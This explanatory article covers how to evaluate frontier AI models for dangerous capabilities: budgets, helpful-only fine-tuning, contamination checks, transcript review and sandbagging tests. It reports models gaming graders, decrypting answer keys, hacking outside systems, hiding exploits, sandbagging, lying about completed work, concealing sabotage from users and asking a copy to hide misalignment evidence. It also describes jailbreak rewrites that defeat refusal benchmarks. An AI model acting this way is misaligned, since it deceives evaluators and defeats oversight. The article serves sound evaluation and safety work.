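The gains on the first two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, models stopped improving at a tiny budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit.

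AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by plotting the cost per success at a range of budgets. This cost is high at small budgets, where almost no attempts succeed, then falls, and finally rises again as attempts that won't succeed keep running. The lowest point is a good guide to what a criminal looking for any easy target would spend. An attacker who needs to get into one particular network may spend much more, so claims about that kind of attacker need results at larger budgets.

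### Repeated attempts

Letting a model retry multiplies the cost of a test, but each retry requires no new skill. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit more answers within a single run, which raised scores by 6 to 17 points depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, retries added 25 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong for the model, and 9 when it didn't.

The researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, which is too generous when an attacker can't tell which answer is right. On most of the benchmarks, scores fell when they counted only the first or last answer from runs without feedback.

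Testers can also divide a budget among several fresh attempts instead of one long run. Splitting it ten ways raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse than with one long run. So it is worth trying both approaches on a small sample before spending most of the budget.

Giving a model repeated attempts at a task simulates an attacker who can fail without consequences. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper on OpenAI's gpt-oss model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated that it would take 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker searching public source code for flaws on their own computers might manage that many, but one attacking a live network would risk discovery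 long before then.

### Removing refusals

Refusals can make a score hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 30 of the other 60. Its score is 30%, but without refusals it could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The model's 50% success rate on the tasks it attempted may not apply to the refused tasks, which could be harder or easier.

The usual remedy is to test a helpful-only version. Wallace and colleagues made one from gpt-oss with an extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its ability on a general science benchmark. The released model scored zero on written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After being trained to comply and trained further in biology, it scored above 20%, the approximate expert score.

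This step is easy for a developer, but outside testers usually depend on the developer to supply such a version. It approximates what someone could get from the model by downloading or stealing the weights, or by using a good jailbreak. People have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so an attacker who has the weights is a realistic threat.

A helpful-only model can still perform below its full ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that it may keep some aversion to harmful tasks, or imitate what a person would write when a less human approach would work better. The helpful-only version may also come from an earlier stage of training than the released model, as it did in some of the Mythos 5.1 tests, which could make it weaker. Testers can check whether it is weaker by running both versions on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.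 They should also report how often the helpful-only version refused.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, either on demonstrations of good answers or with reinforcement learning. To test how well fine-tuning uncovers hidden ability, Greenblatt and colleagues built models whose full ability they already knew. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability by fine-tuning, without the password.

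For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Reinforcement learning also worked in many cases where the researchers could recognise good answers but had only poor ones to start from. But when the demonstrations were often wrong, adding more of them didn't restore the model's full ability, which is a problem for testing a model that surpasses the people writing the demonstrations.

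In a follow-up, *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the locks harder to break by also training the model's internal activity to differ when the password was missing. Prompting could still recover the ability on multiple-choice questions. Prompting failed on coding tasks, but fine-tuning worked. Activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity, was ineffective.

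Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) have since done this without retraining. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, they set one component of the model's internal activity to roughly the value it has when the model answers honestly. This recovered 94% to 101% of the missing performance across eleven password-locked models, with as few as two to five pairs of examples. The component to adjust depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the poor performance, and a real tester may not know the cause.

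A real tester also has no password for producing honest answers to compare against. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) addresses this by writing the start of the model's answer for it. This partly restores the hidden ability, and the result is used as a stand-in for honest behaviour. All these experiments used artificial locks, so they are better evidence about the elicitation methods than about how a model might underperform on its own.

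Fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes existing behaviours more likely from training that adds behaviours the model could not reach before. Fine-tuning can do either, whichever kind is used. The distinction hardly matters if attackers can get the weights, because they could do the same training. But if they can only send prompts, a score that came from new skills overstates what they could get the model to do.

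### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The best-documented example of fine-tuning a model to help decide whether to release it is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that anyone can download and modify. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss as this attacker might, using OpenAI's most effective reinforcement-learning methods.

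For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for it to find. Scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four tests and did worse on the other three.

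For hacking, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. Its score on harder, professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and it failed every simulated network unless it got hints. Three other approaches added no more than four points each. Many failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early. A better harness might have prevented some of these. The researchers list their simple harness and small training sets among the study's limitations.

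According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the High level in either area. The comparison with o3 supports this conclusion only if o3 was below High, which outsiders couldn't check.

METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. They had to be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI said it adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight as adopted. In response to METR, OpenAI added the training on faulty protocols and corrected a version of the protocol test that had overstated performance. METR also asked how scores changed with computing budget in both biology and hacking, and OpenAI published this for one evaluation.

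METR considered five of the six urgent requests met. The exception was the request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. The review therefore gives some assurance that OpenAI tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, but much less that it interpreted the scores correctly. The review was also narrow, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published text.

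### Deciding whether a curve has flattened

Suppose testers give two models one attempt at each of 200 hacking tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens. If they record how many tokens each success took, they can calculate the success rate at any smaller limit without rerunning the test.

| Budget per attempt (tokens) | Model N | Model P |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12% | 12% |
| 5 million | 19% | 24% |
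| 10 million | 22% | 27% |
| 25 million | 26% | 28% |
| 50 million | 29% | 28% |

The testers should plot these results with budget on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance. Model N's curve is then close to a straight line. On an ordinary scale it seems to be levelling off, because the last 25 million tokens added only 3 points while the first million added 12.

McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

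slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀(2)

For Model N, the gain is (29 − 26) ÷ 0.301, or about 10 points for every tenfold increase in budget. They treat anything below 1 point as weak remaining growth, so Model N is clearly still improving. If the trend continued, its score would reach 35% at about 200 million tokens.

Model P's measured slope is zero, but 200 attempts are too few to show that its true slope is close to zero. With no new successes in those attempts, the 95% upper bound on the share of tasks first solved during the last doubling is about 1.5%, which corresponds to a slope of 5 points. The testers would need about 1,000 attempts without a new success to show that the slope is below 1 point.

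They should also look at how the failed attempts ended. If most ran out of tokens, the token budget is still limiting the model. If the model gave up or kept repeating the same answer, more tokens may not help, but a better harness might. A time limit or a cap on the number of steps can also flatten a curve artificially.

The report could then describe the results like this:

- **Model N:** "In this harness, the model solved 29% of tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Its success rate was still rising by about 10 points per tenfold increase in budget, so this is a lower bound."
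- **Model P:** "In this harness, the model solved 28% of tasks, with no new successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens. We can't rule out slow further growth, and we did not test other harnesses or fine-tuning."

Testers can wrongly expect a curve to flatten just beyond the last measurement. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the blogger joelbkr recalls that his team expected this on a set of difficult machine-learning research tasks because the models of the time seemed so clumsy. When more data came in, the curve still hadn't flattened. However, METR (2026) thinks that on most tasks today, AI systems' gains from extra spending shrink faster than people's do. Testers who can't afford the larger budget should therefore report the slope and treat any projection as a guess.

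### Safety margins for later improvements

A model's weights may stay the same for a year while the people using it get better tools and cheaper tokens. A developer can allow for this by acting at a score below the real threshold. Suppose the threshold on the 200 hacking tasks is 50%, and the developer will test Model N again in six months. If an attacker might be able to afford ten times as many tokens by then, the curve suggests a margin of 10 points. If harness improvements over the past six months added 8 points for a similar model, the developer might widen the margin by another 8 and act at 32%.

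Model N's 29% is below that level, but the margin of error for 200 tasks puts its upper bound at about 34%, so the developer should add the safeguards now or run more tasks. The 18-point margin is also rough, because improvements may overlap, or they may reinforce each other, as when a better harness lets a model use a budget it would otherwise have wasted.

Developers can use a smaller margin if they test more often. Redwood Research recommends repeating evaluations as harnesses and training methods improve. This works as long as the developer keeps the weights secure and can respond to a worse result. After an open-weight release, the developer can't take the model back, so the margin has to cover anything people might later do with it. Redwood doubts that a developer could build a test that stands in for the whole machine-learning research community.

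### Whether the attacker is realistic

A developer might object that no real attacker has a helpful-only model, a million-dollar training run and 100 million tokens for every attempt, as the attacker in such a test does. Restricting a model because of an imaginary attacker would then deprive legitimate users of it for no benefit. OpenAI has raised a similar concern about safeguard tests.

Testers can largely answer this by publishing the whole curve. The low end shows what an amateur with $10 could get the model to do, and the high end shows what a government or a rich criminal group could. Without the high end, nobody could judge the risk from well-funded attackers. If the model fails even under the strongest elicitation, attackers with fewer resources are unlikely to do better.

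The cost of a method can also be a poor guide to who will benefit from it. Each attacker has to pay for his own tokens, but one group can pay for fine-tuning and then share the resulting model with everyone. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own purposes and publishes the new weights. OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker did not cover this case, even though an attacker with almost no money could use the published model.

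The objection is stronger for a model available only through the developer's service. If customers can't fine-tune the model, its score after fine-tuning mainly shows what someone who stole the weights could do. To assess what customers could do, the developer can leave out fine-tuning, but it should still test a helpful-only version unless it has good evidence that jailbreaks fail.

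## Checking for leaked answers, cheating and broken tasks

Even with good elicitation, leaked answers and cheating can make a score too high, and broken tasks can make it too low. Testers can't detect these problems from the score alone, so they have to examine the tasks, the training data and the records of individual runs.

### How answers leak

Contamination, the leaking of test tasks or answers to a model, is usually accidental. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where people publish benchmark questions and solutions. Many programming benchmarks reuse real bugs whose fixes are public.

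Suppose 20 of 100 hacking tasks have leaked. The model solves 95% of those, or 19, and 40% of the other 80, or 32. The developer reports a score of 51%, although the model's success rate on unfamiliar tasks is 40%. Removing the leaked tasks corrects the score only if the developer finds them all. If it finds 12 of the 20, the remaining 88 tasks still include 8 leaked ones, and the score falls to 45%.

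A model with internet access can also find answers during a test. In its own test logs, CAISI found that some models had looked up walkthroughs for capture-the-flag challenges and others had looked up newer versions of the code on programming benchmarks. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, and decrypted the answers. Encrypting a published answer key is therefore weak protection if the model can also get the means to decrypt it.

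Some models have gone further than searching. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* mentions an incident in which OpenAI models tried to hack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to get a benchmark solution.

Turning off internet access would make the elicitation worse, because real attackers let their models browse. A reasonable compromise is to leave access on, block the pages known to contain the tasks, and log every page the model opens.

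### Ways to detect contamination

The most direct check is an overlap search, in which the developer looks for long runs of words, say 13 in a row, that appear in both the training data and the test. Outsiders can rarely do this because they don't have the training data. The search also misses translations and paraphrases, including forum posts that explain the solution. It can flag harmless matches too, such as a standard software licence.

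Benchmark creators can make leaked tasks easier to find in training data by putting a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in every file. Developers can then exclude any document that contains it. Outsiders can give a model the first half of the string and see whether it produces the rest. But a person who copies a task into a blog post will probably leave the string out, and a model that can complete the string may have been trained only on the page that introduces the benchmark, without any of the tasks.

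OpenAI recommends checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. A tester might give the name of a hacking challenge and ask which file contains the flag. A correct answer that nobody could have guessed is strong evidence of a leak. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the task is clean, because a model may use something it learned in training without being able to recite it. Asking the same kind of question about tasks written after the model's training ended shows how often it guesses such details correctly.

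Rewriting the tasks lets a team estimate the effect of leaks without finding each one. The team changes the names, numbers and setting but keeps the difficulty the same, then compares the scores. Say the model in the example falls from 51% to 38%. Part of that drop could come from the rewriting, if it made the tasks harder. The team can estimate this with an older model whose training ended before the originals were published. If the older model drops by 2 points, about 11 of the 13 points are probably due to leaks. A rewrite that changes only the names may not reveal much, because a model that has learned how to solve the originals can still use the same method.

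Entirely new tasks are better evidence, but once published, they may end up in the next model's training data. Evaluators therefore keep many of their best tasks private. Even then, every test sends the tasks to the company running the model, which might store them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that companies hosting the open models METR tests must not retain any data, because some of the tasks are private.

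### NIST's blind tests

NIST started a blind testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Outside researchers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and developers submit models. NIST tests the models in a closed environment and publishes their scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, but NIST (2026) hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests and to handle sensitive but unclassified government data.

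AITE can't yet support a claim about weapons or hacking. Its first three tests are image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Participation is voluntary. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has warned against treating the early scores as a guide to performance in real use. But the arrangement would suit dangerous-capability tests well, because the people who hold such tasks often have security reasons not to publish them.

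Keeping tasks secret also prevents outsiders from finding broken ones. The organisation that holds them could let a few independent experts inspect them under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the tasks after it stops using them.

### Tests that make a model look safer

Training on material about a hacking test usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but training on material about an alignment test can make it look safer. Suppose researchers publish a scenario in which a model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and nearly all the news articles and blog posts that discuss it treat blackmail as the wrong choice. A later model trained on this text may recognise the scenario and refuse to blackmail the executive, yet behave worse in an unfamiliar situation with a similar temptation. A model could also pick up the bad behaviour from the many stories about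 it.

A developer can look for this by writing new scenarios with the same temptation in a different setting. If a model misbehaves in 1 of 200 runs of the published scenarios and 14 of 200 runs of the new ones, the 7% rate is a better guide to its behaviour than the 0.5% rate. The developer could also run both sets on an older model to check whether the new scenarios are just more tempting.

Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests have a related weakness. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used public collections of such requests. The requests are full of phrases a real criminal would be unlikely to type, like "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught". Golchin and Wetter suspected that models were refusing because of this wording.

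To find out, they had a language model rewrite each request. It replaced the alarming words with neutral ones and moved real people and institutions into an invented setting, such as a game world, while keeping the intent and the relevant details. Another model judged whether each answer was both unsafe and practical. Across ten models, attacks succeeded on average 3.86% of the time with AdvBench's original wording and 87.54% after rewriting. For HarmBench, the success rate rose from 10.55% to 79.10%. It rose about as much on a third dataset they hadn't used to design the method.

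Someone who saw only the 3.86% would conclude that these models were well protected. The 87.54% may be somewhat too high, because it relies on a model to judge whether instructions written for a game world would also work in the real one. But even if half of those successes were useless in practice, the 3.86% would still be far too low.

The two datasets also contain a lot of repetition. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are nearly identical to at least one other request. By a looser standard of similarity, only about 11% of the 520 are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse its near-copies, so 520 refusals provide much less information than 520 independent tests would.

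### How models cheat

One form of cheating, which CAISI calls "grader gaming", is when a model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring without doing the intended work. On programming benchmarks, CAISI caught models adding code that applied only to the tests, or disabling the checks that would have exposed an error. On some hacking tasks, models crashed the server with a generic flood attack instead of exploiting the vulnerability the task was about.

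Cheating makes a score wrong even if the model didn't mean to deceive anyone. The model may have cheated because the task's rules were vague, or because training rewarded it for getting a high score by any means.

METR's measurements of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol show how large the error can be, but they require some explanation of the measure METR uses.

### The time-horizon measure

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

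METR's suite has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid skilled professionals to do the work and averaged the times of those who succeeded. The model gets six runs at each task. METR then fits a curve relating success to human time, which can be written like this:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^b

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1 to 1, or 50%. If b is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has odds of 4 to 1 (80%) on 30-minute tasks and 1 to 4 (20%) on eight-hour tasks.

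Real results don't follow this curve exactly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

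The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that this uncertainty hardly affects how fast horizons are doubling. The horizons themselves are less dependable, because they would all change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by about as much as people differ from each other. This matters because safety claims more often depend on one model's horizon than on the trend.

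The measure is weakest for the longest tasks. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In May it warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable.

Suppose, for example, that a model solves 80% of a group of tasks that take people about 11 hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, so its horizon is 44 hours if b is 1 and 176 hours if b is 0.5. When there are few longer tasks to show where the model starts to fail, slightly different results can greatly change the estimate of b, and therefore the horizon.

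METR's November update has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That should help with the shortage of long tasks, but a longer task may also give a model more opportunities to cheat.

### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from cheating. When METR stopped giving credit for those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, which METR was still willing to publish.

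In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite and couldn't get a usable figure. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. In some runs, the model hid an exploit in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the secret tests that would decide its score. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

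The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

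METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting the runs as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, and the resulting figure is far outside the range in which the suite is reliable. Counting them as failures understates the model's ability if it took shortcuts on tasks it could have completed honestly. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

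A modest amount of cheating can therefore have a very large effect on a time horizon. Suppose 100 runs include 50 honest successes, 12 cheating runs and 38 failures. The overall success rate is 50% if the cheating runs count as failures, 57% if they are excluded and 62% if they count as successes. But if most of the cheating happened on the longest tasks, the same choice could move the point where the fitted curve crosses 50% from 11 hours to far beyond the end of the data.

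METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared under a nondisclosure agreement, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was sensible in the circumstances, but this evidence is much weaker than a successful test would have been. Cheating could have inflated the other scores too, and a trend is least useful for spotting a model that has jumped ahead of it.

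METR could have tried to recover a measurement by closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks. This takes time, and the model might find new loopholes, but it is the only way to handle the cheating that replaces an assumption with data. Clearer rules might also help, since METR thinks the harness prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. The model misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed incidents during internal use and reported them to METR, which suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because it might have learned to avoid detection. This concern had some basis, since one kind of incident OpenAI reported was the model trying to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A developer that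 reports a falling cheating rate therefore also needs to show that it can still detect cheating.

### How common cheating is

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since looked for cheating across its hacking tests. An AI monitor read the full record of each run and flagged anything outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all the models tested attempted to cheat without being prompted to, and The Decoder gives the rates.

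| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These cases are attempts to cheat, and many failed. The true rates of attempts may be higher, because the monitor can miss some. AISI reads the transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published scores. AISI found no clear sign that more capable models cheat more often, and it thinks the details of a model's training matter more.

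GPT-5.6 Sol cheated slightly less often than GPT-5.4 in AISI's tests, but it caused METR far more trouble. The two organisations used different tasks and rules, so their rates aren't directly comparable. If a model is reported to cheat in about one run in eight, a tester still needs to know which tasks those runs were on and whether the model got credit for them.

AISI also tried two ways of detecting cheating that take less effort. It asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They didn't consistently admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. It also read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write while working. In 87% of its cheating cases, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action, because the model controls when it writes any. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign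 of the cheating. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

So the written reasoning can confirm a suspicion, but its silence doesn't clear a run. Reviewers have to look at what the model did.

### Broken tasks

One of AISI's hacking tasks was impossible to solve because someone had set it up incorrectly. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI said the attempt could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure.

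The run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the intended task, so it shouldn't count towards the score. But it is useful evidence of the model's hacking ability and of how it behaves when it gets stuck. Testers should keep such runs and report them separately rather than delete them.

Most broken tasks have ordinary faults, such as a wrong official answer, a missing file, or instructions that leave out something the scorer requires. These faults make a model look less capable than it is. If 10 of 100 tasks are impossible and the model solves 72 of the others, it scores 72%, but it solved 80% of the solvable tasks. A fault can also raise the score, as when the task's files include the answer.

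Even careful review can miss broken tasks. To create a programming benchmark called SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently check each of 1,699 problems, and it kept 500. It later audited 138 of those that its o3 model did not consistently solve. In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it no longer used the benchmark and reported that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that could reject a correct solution. Some tests required a detail that the instructions never mentioned.

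That makes at least 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so about 96 problems remained unsolved, and many of those may have been impossible to solve honestly. A score well above 84% can be a sign of contamination, because the model would have to pass some of the faulty tests, either by luck or because it had seen the original solutions in training. OpenAI considered such exposure a growing problem with this benchmark.

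Testers can find many broken tasks before the test by having a person solve each one, or at least by running a known correct solution through the scorer. After the test, they should closely check any task that every model failed, and check some of the solved tasks just as closely. If they look for faults only among the failures, every correction will raise the score.

Evaluators should decide whether to remove a task based only on its faults. One way to ensure this is to have a reviewer decide without knowing whether the model passed. Otherwise, a team that wants a low score can find something unrealistic about any task the model solved.

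### Reviewing transcripts

The full record of a run is called a transcript, and one large evaluation can produce a thousand of them. Random spot checks easily miss rare cheating. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and appears to succeed in 400, of which 12 are cheating. If a reviewer reads 50 transcripts chosen at random from all 1,000, there is a 54% chance of missing all 12. Only apparent successes can inflate the score, so the reviewer can choose the 50 from those 400 instead. This lowers the chance of missing all 12 to about 20%, which is still too high for a result that might decide a release.

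CAISI therefore recommends using AI to help review transcripts, and METR and AISI both combine AI review with human review. Their methods suggest the following procedure:

1. Before the test, the team writes down what the model may do in each task and tells the model the rules.
2. An AI reviewer reads every transcript. CAISI gives its reviewer a list of the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude. It adds an "other" category for anything new, and a flag for unintended solutions.
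3. The team tests the reviewer on transcripts in which people have already found cheating, to estimate how much it misses. AISI did this and revised its monitor several times to reduce false accusations.
4. People read every flagged success and a random sample of the unflagged ones, concentrating on the tasks that affect the result most. METR also searches for suspicious keywords and has several people check the flagged runs before it changes any scores.
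5. People read some of the failures as well, looking for broken tasks, refusals and runs that ended because the model ran out of tokens.
6. The team fixes the faults and runs the affected tasks again if it can.

METR needs at least one to two weeks to complete a time-horizon evaluation, including this review. A developer that gives outside testers only a few days may get a score that nobody has had time to check.

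### Reporting disqualified runs

OpenAI asks evaluators to report which apparent successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that decision. The easiest way to show how much it depends is to give the score both with those successes counted and with them disqualified.

Suppose a model makes six attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks and appears to succeed in 330 of the 600 runs. Reviewers find that three tasks were impossible, which removes 18 failed runs, and that 42 of the successes came from cheating. The team closes the loopholes and repeats those 42 runs, and the model succeeds without cheating in 15 of them.

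| Treatment | Successes | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 330 | 600 | 55.0% |
| Broken tasks removed, cheating counted as success | 330 | 582 | 56.7% |
| Broken tasks removed, cheating runs discarded | 288 | 540 | 53.3% |
| Broken tasks removed, cheating counted as failure | 288 | 582 | 49.5% |
| Broken tasks removed, cheating runs repeated | 303 | 582 | 52.1% |

If the threshold for extra safeguards is 50%, a developer that reported only the 49.5% could say that the model fell just short, even though the repeated runs put it just over. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, the margin of error is also about 8 points in either direction, so the developer couldn't rule out that the model is above the threshold, whichever of these treatments it used.

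## Checking whether the model underperformed on purpose

A score can still be too low after testers fix every broken task and disqualify every cheating run, because the model may have sandbagged, meaning it deliberately underperformed in the test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) credits the definition for AI models to van der Weij and colleagues, whose 2024 experiments showed that people could prompt language models to do badly specifically on tests of dangerous capabilities.

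### What counts as sandbagging

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 biology tasks but could have solved 70. The testers may have given it a bad harness, which is poor elicitation. The model may have openly declined 30 tasks, which is refusal and is easy to see in the transcripts. It may have deliberately given wrong answers to tasks it could solve, which is sandbagging. Or the developer may have trained it to do badly on anything that looks like a test, in which case the developer is deceiving the evaluators and the model may have no motive.

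These categories can overlap. Taylor and colleagues point out that training a model to stop refusing may remove only the open refusals and unintentionally leave it doing worse on the same requests without saying so. A failed attempt to delete dangerous knowledge could also suppress the knowledge by accident, leaving it in the model.

The cause of a misleadingly low score matters, even though the score is equally wrong in every case. If the cause was poor elicitation, the team can improve the harness and rerun the test. If the model underperformed on purpose, its other results are suspect too, including those from alignment tests.

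To sandbag on its own initiative, a model has to recognise the test, have a reason to fail it, and be able to fail plausibly. The reason might be that a high score would lead the developer to restrict the model or train the ability away. Failing plausibly is hard because the model has to make the kind of mistakes a weaker model would make, at about the right rate, and do so consistently across tasks. If a developer can rule out any one of these conditions, it can rule out this kind of sandbagging. As of late 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that leading models already had many of the necessary abilities but probably couldn't reliably sandbag undetected without special training.

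### Giving the model a reason to fail

Apollo Research asks a model similar questions with and without an incentive to fail. To create the incentive, it tells the model that a high score might lead its developer to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. If the model is less accurate only when it has this incentive, it can evidently do the task and is holding back.

This method has detected sandbagging in real models. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that Apollo Research found not to sandbag on any of these tasks. According to OpenAI, it answered every question correctly on two of the tests, with or without an incentive to sandbag. On a third, it scored 99.6% despite an incentive to score below 50%.

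However, 52% of the samples in the incentive condition of that third test showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison runs. In some samples, the model called it a "sandbagging/deception eval". The model may have answered honestly because it was not inclined to sandbag, or because it recognised that the test was for sandbagging.

The other 48% of samples are more reassuring, because the model's accuracy on them would be about 99% even if they contained all the wrong answers. So it also almost always answered correctly when it showed no clear suspicion, although it could have been suspicious without writing so. GPT-5.5 also didn't behave well throughout Apollo's tests. It lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, a higher rate than either of its two predecessors.

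OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose accuracy did not fall when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. In another of Apollo's sandbagging assessments, the model was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. Such misunderstandings make both low and high scores harder to interpret. A model might do badly because it thinks the testers want a low score, or do well only because it doesn't understand what is at stake.

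Incentive tests have other weaknesses. GPT-5.5's near-perfect scores suggest that the questions were easy for it, and deliberate mistakes on easy questions stand out. They would be harder to notice on difficult tasks. Small drops are also hard to detect. With 200 questions in each condition, a fall from 90% to 85% could easily be due to chance, yet five points may be enough to keep a model under a threshold.

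### Reading the model's reasoning

If a model writes in its reasoning that it should fail a question to avoid restrictions, testers need little other evidence that it underperformed on purpose. Its final answers are much less likely to reveal this intent. In a related test, AISI researchers placed GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where sabotage of safety research was already under way. OpenAI reports that the model actively continued the sabotage about 1% of the time. In 76% of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not mention it in its messages to the user.

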